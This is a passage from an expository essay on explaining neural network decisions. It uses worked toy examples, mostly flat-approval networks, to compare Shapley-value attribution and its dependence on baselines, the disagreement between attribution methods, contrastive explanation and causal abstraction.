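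From the baseline (0, 0), switching one input leaves the product at 0 because the other input is still 0. Switching the other input then raises the product to 6. Each input is switched second in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 3.

With baseline (1, 1), the output starts at 1. If we switch x1 first, it adds 1 and then x2 adds 4. If we switch x2 first, it adds 2 and then x1 adds 3. The averages are 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, and they sum to 5, the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. With a third baseline, (0, 2), x1 is by far the larger contributor.

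| Baseline | Added by x1 alone | Added by x2 alone | Extra when both change | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The Shapley value is popular partly because it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the total. Symmetry requires two factors to get the same share if they make the same difference in every combination. The null-player condition gives nothing to a factor that never makes a difference. Linearity requires each factor's share of the sum of two outputs to equal the sum of its shares of each output.

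Only one rule meets all four conditions, because we can split any set of outputs into pieces, each of which appears only when every factor in a particular group is present. The null-player condition gives factors outside the group none of that piece, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to share it equally. Linearity then lets us add up each factor's shares. In the table, each input gets what it adds alone plus half of the extra that appears only when both are present.

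The equal division of the interaction therefore comes from the symmetry condition. Applied to Lewontin's second wall, the rule gives half the credit to the man who mixed the mortar and half to the man who laid the bricks, since neither could have built anything without the other. This would be a fair way to split their pay, but it doesn't measure how much of the wall each man built. Shapley's theorem doesn't refute Lewontin, because it proves only that shares that meet these conditions must divide the interaction equally.

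Even a fixed baseline doesn't always settle the shares. Another popular method, *Integrated Gradients*, moves all the inputs gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. For x1 × x2, it gives the same shares as the Shapley value. But suppose the output is x1 × x2 × x2, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0). The Shapley shares are one half each, whereas Integrated Gradients gives one third to x1 and two thirds to x2. The theorem doesn't rule out the second answer, because it covers only rules that switch each input fully or not at all.

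### Shares in the two small networks

We apply the Shapley value to the two running examples, using a flat with no features as the baseline. In the equal-weights case, the fifth feature to arrive turns the rejection into an approval. Each of the flat's seven features arrives fifth in one seventh of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/7, and the two features the flat lacks get zero.

In the strong-and-weak case, the strong feature tips the decision if it arrives second, third, fourth or fifth, because the weak features before it sum to between 1 and 4. Those are four of the six positions, so its share is 2/3. If it arrives first or last, a weak feature tips the decision instead. Each of the five weak features gets an equal share of the remaining third, or 1/15.

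The degree of responsibility gave all six features the same score of 1/2. The Shapley value is calculated over every order, so it reflects how much more often the strong feature is decisive. But it doesn't match the weights either, since the strong feature's share is ten times a weak feature's and its weight is only four times as large. The Banzhaf index, another measure from the study of voting, counts combinations instead of orders. The strong feature is decisive in 30 of the 32 combinations of the other features, and a weak feature in only 2 of 32, so the ratio becomes fifteen to one. The Banzhaf scores here sum to 1.25, so they break the efficiency condition. All these measures except the degree of responsibility rank the strong feature first, but by different margins.

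Changing the baseline can reverse the order. Suppose we compare the approved flat with a rejected one that has only the strong feature. Adding any one of the weak features would have got the rejected flat approved, so each weak feature now gets 1/5 of the credit and the strong feature gets none. In the equal-weights case, we could compare the approved flat with one that has just four of its seven features. The other three features would get 1/3 each, and the four shared features would get nothing.

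### What it means for a feature to be absent

To calculate Shapley values for a real model, researchers need to know what it would do without certain features. But a network needs a value for every input, so they must choose a replacement for each absent feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common options: inserting a fixed baseline value, inserting values drawn from other cases and averaging the results, or averaging only over cases that match the features that were kept. The last two give the same shares of credit when the features are statistically independent, but generally give different shares otherwise.

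Suppose that a network approves a flat if and only if it is quiet. Half of all flats are quiet, and the quiet ones are exactly those away from main roads. The network approves one flat, and we want to explain why its output is 1 when the average is one half. If we fill in unknown features with values from other flats, quietness gets the whole difference of one half and distance from main roads gets nothing. If we average only over flats that match this one on the known features, the two features get one quarter each, because knowing that a flat is away from main roads is enough to predict approval. The second answer might suit someone who wants to know what a flat's location reveals about the network's decisions, but someone who asks what the network used should reject it, because the network never used the location.

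The choice of baseline is harder to settle. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a feature that is relevant under one baseline can become irrelevant under another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so using zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can lead to quite different attributions. For instance, no income value obviously represents the absence of information about income.

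Some subjects have a natural baseline. *LandscapeSHAP* divides credit among the holes and other topological features of a shape, and argues that an empty diagram is a natural choice because it has no topology. But it lets the user choose another baseline, such as the average of a dataset. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which studies financial language, replaces missing words with those of a baseline text. To find how much "strong" contributes to a sentence about profits, a researcher must first decide what would replace it.

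*OperatorSHAP* (2026) makes the choice of baseline explicit for networks that model physical systems. Filling a hidden region with zeros measures the region's contribution relative to its absence, while filling it with an average measures the effect of its deviation from that average. The resulting maps need not be correlated. Yet in a comparison of two baselines on two physical problems, the explanations scored about equally well for faithfulness when each was tested against its own baseline. Two very different maps can therefore both be accurate, because they measure effects relative to different baselines.

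### Methods that disagree

People who use these methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Only one thought the raw numbers from different methods were directly comparable.

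The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and a neural network classified each defendant as likely or unlikely to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed even more about a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their 11 top-ranked words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. Two methods that scored whole regions of an image had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

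When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. The researchers suggest that as models become more complex, explanation methods may be more likely to miss the true explanation and to produce different false ones. Their suggestion assumes that there is one true explanation.

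Their own results suggest that the methods also disagree partly because they measure different things. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, while Integrated Gradients divides up the change in output from a baseline, so they can disagree without either being mistaken. On the defendants, the two consistently disagreed, but Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. The product example behaves similarly. At (2, 3), the gradient is 3 for x1 and 2 for x2, so it ranks x1 first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 for both, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) also gives a tie. From (1, 1), Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first.

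Some disagreement between methods comes from error, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that Shapley values are unique once we specify the model, the input and what it means for a feature to be absent, but that practical tools approximate them by sampling. More computing reduces the sampling error. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested whether six methods systematically favour certain words or positions, using two text classifiers from the BERT family of language models. If a method favours the first word regardless of how the model uses it, its disagreement with other methods comes from error rather than from a difference in what they measure.

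How much explanation methods disagree also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. If this works, it produces a model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

Language models raise a further question about which features should share the credit, because they choose each word partly in response to the words they have already written. If a model writes that condo A is brighter and then picks A, a method may give most of the credit for the pick to the word "brighter". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for reading this result as an answer about the prompt. The result doesn't show which part of the prompt led the model to write "brighter". The paper therefore recommends judging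 each method against the question it is meant to answer.

### What a share cannot predict

Some people use a feature's share to predict what would happen if that feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail badly. The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used family of tools based on the Shapley value.

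Suppose a loan model's score rises by 5 points as income goes from zero to £40,000, then falls slightly as income goes from £40,000 to £45,000. An applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline is zero. Income correctly gets a contribution of plus 5. But she would be wrong to conclude that earning a little more would raise her score, because the contribution measures the total change in score between zero and £40,000 and doesn't show the effect of a small change from her current income.

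The theorem generalises this. For any contribution and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model that has both, and neural networks are easily flexible enough. So unless we know more about the model, a test based only on the contribution can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing about the nearby behaviour. The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear, because all these methods then describe its behaviour correctly.

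Trained networks might avoid such awkward shapes, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on five datasets of tables and three of images, training ten networks on each. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to a feature mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. Integrated Gradients' performance depended on the baseline, but the researchers saw no way to know in advance which baseline would be right.

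Some features largely determine one another, like quietness and distance from main roads. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The 2022 theorem concerns what people can infer from one number about another. It doesn't show that a network's behaviour is indeterminate. Whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score has a definite answer, and a researcher can find it by changing the income and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that for ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small but real effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

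### Reasons that add like forces

If interaction makes shares arbitrary, one could look for a way to describe reasons so that they always add. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer one in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*. They start from the philosophical idea that reasons for belief act like forces. Black clouds push a person towards believing that it will rain, a good forecast pushes her away from that belief, and the two combine as physical forces do.

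To apply this to a network, a researcher chooses a set of situations, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels. The *reasons vector* of a unit is the list of its activities in those situations. The researcher combines the reasons of several units by adding their vectors. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", corresponds to the situations in which it is true.

The researcher must also choose a *prior*, which assigns each situation a probability before the unit is taken into account. To include the unit, the researcher multiplies each probability by e to the power of the unit's activity in that situation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability toward situations in which the unit is more active. The unit's strength as a reason for a proposition is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the proposition's odds change. The strength is positive if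 the unit counts in favor of the proposition and negative if it counts against it.

For example, in a set of four equally probable flats, two are quiet and two are noisy. One unit has activity 2 for the first quiet flat and 0 for the rest. It raises the odds that the flat is quiet from 1 to about 4.2, so it is a reason for "the flat is quiet" with a strength of about 0.72. If the prior instead gives the first quiet flat a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.4, the strength drops to about 0.41, even though the unit has not changed.

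A second unit has activity 2 for the second quiet flat and 0 for the rest. With equal probabilities, its strength is also about 0.72. The sum of the two vectors has activity 2 for both quiet flats and a strength of exactly 1, less than the 1.43 we get by adding the separate strengths. Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge that strengths of this kind do not generally add. So although the vectors combine like forces, we have no unique way to divide the combined strength between the two units. Interaction arises again when we ask how much each unit supported a particular proposition.

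The theory did well in experiments. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained LeNet, a classic image network, to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For each digit, they took images of it and found the 20 units in one hidden layer that counted most strongly against it. They then pushed the activity of these units far in the opposite direction. This always stopped the network from recognising the digit, except with the digit 1, where it worked less often. Making the network choose a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. After they trained a network to have stronger reasons, the rate was between 60% and 80% for all ten.

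They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on film reviews. They identified the five units that counted most toward a positive verdict and the five that counted most against it. Changing the activity of all ten turned 97.9% of the model's correct positive verdicts into negative ones. A similar intervention turned 98.6% of its correct negative verdicts into positive ones.

These results are good evidence that the method finds units that can control the output, but weaker evidence about why the model made any particular choice. The interventions multiplied a unit's activity by as much as minus seven, and a change that large can reverse a choice even if the unit contributed little to it originally. Strength is also an average over all the situations, so a unit's strength for "the image shows a 3" is the same whichever image the network is given, much as a condo-choosing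 model's weights are the same whichever two condos it is comparing.

The strengths depend on the chosen situations and on the prior, just as Shapley values depend on a baseline. Hornischer and Leitgeb call the set of situations the main conceptual choice in their method. This choice seems to have mattered little in the digit experiment, where they found no qualitative difference when they used training images instead of test images. But both sets contain the same kind of handwriting, and a set with only 3s and 8s might well give a unit a different role.

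### Unfinished questions and missing facts

A hill has a definite height, even though the figure depends on whether we measure from sea level or from the valley floor. Both measurements are correct, and most people understand which one a map uses. Dependence on a baseline usually works this way. Like "Did the man go round the squirrel?", the question "How much did light contribute?" is incomplete, and naming a baseline completes it.

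Sometimes the person asking supplies the baseline. If an applicant asks why the unit rejected her flat but approved her neighbour's, only the features on which the two flats differ can get credit. If she has no comparison in mind and nothing about the subject favours one, several baselines may be acceptable. Her question about the main reason then has a determinate answer only if the same factor ranks first under every acceptable baseline.

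Interaction can leave the division of credit undetermined even after the question is fully specified. With baseline (1, 1), we can check that changing x1 alone would have added 1, that changing x2 alone would have added 2, and that changing both added a further 2. But nothing in the network determines how to divide the further 2 between them. In this respect, asking "how much of the 6 was due to x1?" is more like asking which grain made the heap. If we split the 2 equally, x2 has the larger share, by 3 to 2. If we give all of it to x1, x1 has the larger share by the same margin. A rule for splitting it may be useful, for example if we need to divide a bonus, but it doesn't reveal a fact that was there before we adopted the rule.

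There can still be a main reason when factors interact. With baseline (0, 2), x1 alone adds 4, x2 alone adds nothing, and changing both adds a further 2. Even if we gave x2 all of that extra 2, x1 would have the larger share, 4 to 2. Given that baseline, x1 is determinately the main reason for the output, although there is no fact about whether its exact share was 4, 5 or 6.

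## Contrastive explanation: why this rather than that

Someone who asks why a model picked condo A often has an alternative in mind, such as condo B or a cheaper flat she expected it to prefer. Philosophers call this alternative the *contrast*, and many think every why-question has one, even when the speaker leaves it out.

In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan illustrates contrastive explanation with the question "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" The speaker may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, or why this sample burned rather than other samples. Each question needs a different answer. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that all why-questions ask why one thing is true rather than the other members of a set of alternatives, which he called the contrast class.

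Jonathan Schaffer went further and built contrast into causation itself. As Weber and De Bal (2015) present his account in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, a full causal claim has four parts: one event *rather than* an alternative causes one effect *rather than* another. The claim is typically true if the alternative event would have brought about the alternative effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes views on which only the cause or only the effect has a contrast.

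If these philosophers are right, many choices that seem to lack a determinate reason would have one once the person asking specified a contrast. "What was the reason?" would then be an incomplete question, like "Did the man go round the squirrel?" This is true of only some networks.

### The difference condition

When there is a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government for not storing enough food. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses this example to show that two people can explain the same event differently without disagreeing about its causes. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it is in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

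According to Lipton's *difference condition*, to explain why this happened rather than that, we must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the contrasting case. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but does not explain the contrast.

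David Lewis had suggested that we must instead cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to be near good friends does not explain it, since he had good friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the invitation from Monash would still pass Lewis's test, although it would no longer explain his choice. The same problem arises if a model compares two equally bright condos and picks A. The brightness of A would not have caused the model to pick B, so on Lewis's account it could explain why the model picked A rather than B. On Lipton's account it could not, because B's brightness is its counterpart.

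The difference condition applies only to causes, so we cannot use it to find out which factors had an effect. Suppose the two flat-recommending networks each recommend a flat that is cheap and near, and reject one that is neither. In the network whose hidden units work independently, the differences in price and distance both explain the contrast. In the network whose price unit turns off its distance unit, only the difference in price does.

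Lipton also leaves open what to say when there are several causal differences, whether they work together or against each other. The earlier comparison of two condos has this problem, because three attributes still count in A's favour even though "Why A rather than B?" already names the only alternative.

### Three options and two features

The difference condition works better when there are more options. Suppose a network scores three flats, A, B and C, and picks the one with the highest score. Feature 1 adds 3 points to A and B, and feature 2 adds 2 points to A and C. B and C each start with 1 point.

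| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added by feature 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Added by feature 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Final score | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score without feature 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score without feature 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The network picks A. It would have picked C without feature 1 and B without feature 2. Both features are therefore but-for causes of the choice, and "Why A?" has two correct answers.

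Comparing A with one other flat at a time leaves a single explanation for the network's choice. Feature 2 explains why the network picked A rather than B, because feature 1 helped A and B equally, and without it A would still have beaten B by 2 points to 1. Feature 1 explains why the network picked A rather than C, because without feature 2, A would still have beaten C by 3 points to 1. Explaining why A beat both B and C requires both features.

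Lipton explains why a contrast helps in such cases. When we ask why something happened, we often want to know what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened. That question is usually too vague to answer, because there are many ways for something not to happen. If A had not won, feature 1 might have been missing, or feature 2 might have been. Asking why A won rather than B limits the question to cases where B wins instead. A contrast also holds fixed whatever the two sides have in common, such as the help that A and B both got from feature 1.

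### When a contrast leaves several answers

In the equal-weights case, the flat has seven features and needs any five of them to be approved. The only alternative to approval is rejection, so "Why approved rather than rejected?" is no more specific than "Why approved?" and has the same 21 sufficient reasons.

We can also name an alternative to the cause, as Schaffer recommends. Weber and De Bal give the example of guinea pigs, which are black if they have the gene pair BB or Bb and white if they have bb. For a guinea pig with BB, having BB rather than bb is a cause of its colour, but having BB rather than Bb is not. Similarly, the flat was approved because it had seven features rather than four, not because it had seven rather than six.

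According to *Causation and contrast classes*, a causal claim is well defined only if all the alternatives to the cause would have led to the contrasting effect, or none would. "Seven features rather than fewer" fails this requirement because the unit would also approve a flat with five or six features, but not one with four or fewer. "Seven features rather than four or fewer" meets it. The approval therefore has a determinate cause, but that cause is the number of features, not any particular feature.

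We can get an answer that names a feature by comparing the flat with a different flat. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. The first question compares two people, and the second compares two outcomes for one person. An applicant may similarly compare two flats by asking why the unit approved her neighbour's flat rather than hers.

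Suppose the neighbour's flat has features 1 to 7, and hers has only features 1 to 4. The comparison rules out the four shared features but leaves features 5, 6 and 7. Any one of these would have been enough to get her flat approved, and the neighbour's flat would still have been approved if it had lacked any one of them. Nothing about the unit singles out one of the three.

Now suppose the neighbour's flat has only features 1 to 5. Feature 5 is then the only difference between the flats, so it is the single correct answer to her question. If her flat had features 2 to 5 instead, the answer would be feature 1.

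In general, when features are yes-or-no and none of them was a but-for cause, every input that gets the opposite decision differs from the original in at least two features. A contrast can therefore pick out one factor from several that were all needed, as it did with the three flats, but it cannot reduce an overdetermined choice to a single difference between two inputs. The network's internal steps may still show that only one of the differing features led to the choice.

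Contrasts are more useful when competing causes belong to different levels of description. Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Contrastive mental causation*, argues that a mental property and the physical property that realises it can both cause the same physical effect without troubling overdetermination, because they cause it in contrast with different alternatives. The same approach explains why "The flat had at least five merits" and "The flat had features 1 to 7" are compatible answers. Having at least five merits made a difference in contrast with having fewer, while having features 1 to 7 made a difference in contrast with having only features 1 to 4.

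### Contrasts in research on language models

Researchers often explain why a language model chose one word over another by studying the difference between the two words' output scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) estimates how much each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt adds to each candidate's score. It then subtracts the token's contribution to the alternative from its contribution to the chosen word. For flats A and B, the same subtraction gives 3 − 3 = 0 for feature 1 and 2 − 0 = 2 for feature 2. Subtracting B's starting advantage of 1 leaves A ahead by 1.

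Subtraction also removes contributions that have no effect on the choice. Suppose a third feature added 10 points to every flat's score. A method that explained A's score alone would rank this feature first because it contributes the most, but the network would pick A with or without it.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing explanation methods to answer contrastive questions. One of their prompts for the language model GPT-2 was "Can you stop the dog from". Without a contrast, the methods usually give most credit for a prediction to the word just before it, here "from". That may be accurate, since "from" makes words such as "barking" and "crying" much more likely, but it would not explain why a model chose "barking" rather than "crying". The word "dog" would probably matter more to that choice.

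It is harder to check whether contrastive explanations are right. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* used six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In one kind of test, the models had to choose a word that agreed with something mentioned earlier, as "herself" agrees with "the queen". The researchers defined the evidence for the right choice as the earlier tokens that referred to the same thing. Each explanation method ranked all the tokens by their contributions to the choice. A method scored 1 if its top token belonged to the evidence, 1/2 if the first such token came second, and so on, averaged over the examples. High scores are encouraging, but the test assumes that the models rely on the same words as a grammarian would. If a model used some other clue, a method that correctly identified it would get a low score.

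Another approach is to edit the input until the prediction changes. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a reading test that asks how Ann and her children are travelling to Linda's home. In the passage, Linda and her husband will meet Ann at the train station, and the model answers "by train". To explain why the model did not answer "on foot", a researcher looks for a small edit to the passage that produces that answer. Such an edit shows one way to reverse the choice, but others may be just as small. The equal-weights flat, for example, has 35 necessary reasons, which Darwiche and Ji identify with contrastive explanations.

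Researchers also use contrasts to find the parts of a network that matter for a choice. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes activation patching with a pair of prompts, "The manager" and "The managers". The correct next word is "is" after the first and "are" after the second. The researcher copies one component's activity from the second run into the first and measures how much the gap between the scores for "is" and "are" changes.

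Using a pair of prompts applies Lipton's point about holding fixed whatever the two sides share. A component that responds only to the mention of a job has the same activity in both runs, so swapping that activity between runs changes nothing. This works even for similarities the researcher has not noticed.

Patching one component at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. Mueller warns that it systematically misses causes when a choice is overdetermined, for example when either of two components would be enough to make the model write "is".

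Researchers' findings also depend on which effect they choose to explain. In a numbered list, the small language model Pythia 70M predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. According to Mueller, earlier researchers traced which parts of the model contribute to this prediction. They found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not find what activates it. Mueller used the same method to explain that feature's activation instead of the final scores, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, to lists of numbers and to increasing sequences. Both analyses can be correct because they explain different effects.

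### Does the person asking choose the reason?

If the reason is feature 2 for someone asking about flat B and feature 1 for someone asking about flat C, the reason may seem to depend on the person asking and not on the network. Van Fraassen partly agrees in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*. He holds that there is an objective fact about which events led up to an outcome, but that context determines which of them we pick out with "because".

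Van Fraassen thinks context also affects claims about what would happen if things were different. Suppose one person knows that a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder and says, "If Tom lit that fuse, there would be an explosion." Another knows that Tom is very cautious and would disconnect the fuse first, so she says there would be no explosion. They need not disagree, because they hold different facts fixed. Van Fraassen concludes that science does not contain or imply such claims, except when they hold in every context.

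Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that context alone cannot solve the problems of explanation, because unless van Fraassen limits what counts as a relevant answer, anything could explain anything. In the example of the three flats, the network's structure provides such a limit. If someone asks why the network picked A rather than B, "feature 1" is a wrong answer, however much she cares about feature 1. A researcher can also specify exactly what she is holding fixed, for instance by removing feature 2's contributions and leaving everything else unchanged. Any two people who agree on that intervention will calculate the same result, whatever their reasons for asking.

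Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, similarly rejects the assumption that there is an objective fact about whether two events stand in *the* causal relation. He objects to the word "the" because he thinks events can be connected in many ways. Someone who looks for *the* reason for a network's choice may be making the same mistake.

In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) dispute Schaffer's view that causal claims need contrasts. In their example, an assassin puts enough poison in someone's coffee to kill him, and he drinks it and dies. The poisoning caused his death whatever the people discussing it have in mind. They hold that the circumstances, together with general human norms, determine which alternatives matter, so whether something is a cause does not change from one conversation to another. On their view, we could say without any contrast that feature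 1 was a cause of the choice of A, because C would have won without it. We would use a contrast only to decide whether to mention that cause. Schaffer would call the claim incomplete. Both sides can still agree that feature 2 explains why the network picked A rather than B. The equal-weights case is harder, and Montminy and Russo set it aside, acknowledging that they would need to revise their conditions to cover overdetermination.

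People can still choose a contrast to mislead. Weber and De Bal discuss Schaffer's example of a boy who drowned while a lifeguard was napping. The lifeguard's napping rather than paying attention caused the drowning, but his napping rather than leaving to smoke did not, since the boy would have drowned either way. The lifeguard's lawyer might prefer the second comparison, but Schaffer argues that courts should compare what a defendant did with lawful conduct. Similarly, a rejected applicant might want a comparison with someone who differs from her only in age. If the company instead compares her with someone who differs only in income, its explanation could be true but would not answer her question.

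### Choices without an obvious alternative

Some why-questions do not seem to involve any particular alternative. Shan cites Paul Markwick's point that someone may want to know why a flame is green without wondering why it is not red. Shan considers it unsatisfactory to interpret this question as asking why the flame is green rather than not green. That reading also adds little because, as Lipton notes, a flame can fail to be green in many ways.

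This is a practical problem with language models, which score every token they could produce next. A researcher can use the runner-up as the contrast (B, in the example of the three flats), but that is only a convention, and the user may care more about C. Mueller notes that researchers can study the right answer's score alone when there is no clear wrong answer to compare it with. But that score can include contributions that make no difference to the choice, such as the 10 points that one feature added to every flat.

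Using A's probability instead avoids this problem, because the probability depends on how A's score compares with all the others. If the network converts scores into probabilities the way language models usually do, A has a probability of about 67%. This drops to about 24% without feature 1 and 26% without feature 2, so the two features look almost equally important. That is a reasonable answer to "What made A likely?", but it doesn't show that feature 1 made no difference between A and B, or that feature 2 made no difference between A and C.

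Shan also discusses Victor Gijsbers's proposal that a contrastive explanation is a partial answer to a broader question, and that a full answer would cover every possible contrast. For the three flats, the full answer is that A beat B because of feature 2 and beat C because of feature 1. For a language model with thousands of possible next tokens, nobody could list all the answers, though most would be of no interest.

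A choice can still have a single determinate reason when nobody names a contrast, provided that the same factor explains the choice over every reasonable alternative. Suppose that feature 1 added 3 points to all three flats and feature 2 added 2 points to A alone. A would score 5, and B and C would each score 3. Feature 2 would then explain why the network picked A rather than B or C, so "because of feature 2" would answer the question "Why A?"

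## Causal abstraction: whether a network carries out one describable line of reasoning

The features of the three flats were already listed, so anyone could look up what "because of feature 2" referred to. But a person's reason is often a conclusion she reached while deciding. A tenant may take a flat because it is good value, which she worked out from the rent and the floor area. Could a network recommend the flat for that reason if none of its units represents value?

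*Causal abstraction* is a precise account of how value could play a causal role in a network. A researcher writes down a simple causal model in which value is a variable. She then checks whether changing value in the model and changing the corresponding activity in the network always have matching effects. If they do, value plays a causal role in the network, however many units carry it. The lack of a separate part for value, which the 1990 argument relied on, would then not matter. But a match identifies the network's reason only if models based on other reasons fail the same test, and many models can pass it.

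### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first, then z. A simple model of this procedure has an intermediate variable for x + y. An *alignment map* specifies which states of the network count as which values of that variable.

The researcher tests the map with activation patching, called *interchange intervention* in this setting. She runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the values in the part that supposedly carries x + y with the values that part had on another input, the source. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the simple model's intermediate sum changes from 3 to 9, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it passes this trial.

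That trial cannot rule out the other order. A model that adds y and z first would take 5 + 6 = 11 from the source and add the base's 1, which also makes 12. The source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two orders, because adding x and y first still gives 12, but adding y and z first gives 1 + 14 = 15.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in every such trial, for every variable in the simple model. Real networks rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of trials in which the two give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers correctly on all four possible inputs but agrees with the simple model in only 26 of 32 trials, or 81.25%. Further training raised this to 100% without changing any of the four answers. Two networks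 can therefore behave identically on ordinary inputs even though only one matches a given model.

Two invented networks show what a match establishes. The *two-step network* has two hidden units, one holding x + y and the other holding z, and outputs their sum. The *one-step network* has three hidden units, which hold x, y and z, and adds all three at once.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, swapping the first unit of the two-step network changes its value from 3 to 9, and the output is 12. This network cannot match the model that adds y and z first. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both put its hidden units in the state (3, 3), but y + z is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no map, however complicated, could recover y + z from those units.

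The one-step network matches both models. A researcher can give it the source's x + y without disturbing z by raising the first two units by 3 each, which changes the state from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3) and gives 12. She can give it the source's y + z by instead raising the last two units by 4.5 each, which produces (1, 6.5, 7.5) and gives 15. Both models pass every possible trial, even though the network never adds one pair before the other.

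### Distributed alignment search

No single unit of the one-step network holds x + y, so the researcher had to change two units together. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines such *distributed* interchange interventions in general terms. The researcher converts the units' activity into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which coordinates to use. *Distributed alignment search* finds them by training. It starts with some rotation of a layer's activity and assigns a fixed number of the rotated coordinates to the variable. It then runs many interchange interventions, measures how far the network's outputs are from those of the simple model, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference. After training, the researcher measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

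In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this search to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (x, y and z) without error. Through layer 4, they could locate x, y and z separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. Between those layers, adding x and y first matched better than either of the other orders, but no order matched fully. They think this order matched best because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to x but not z when it processes y.

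A simple model whose only variable was the complete sum matched the network perfectly at every layer. This shows only that the directions used in the intervention were enough to carry the inputs' effect on the answer. A perfect score is informative only if the simple model could have been wrong.

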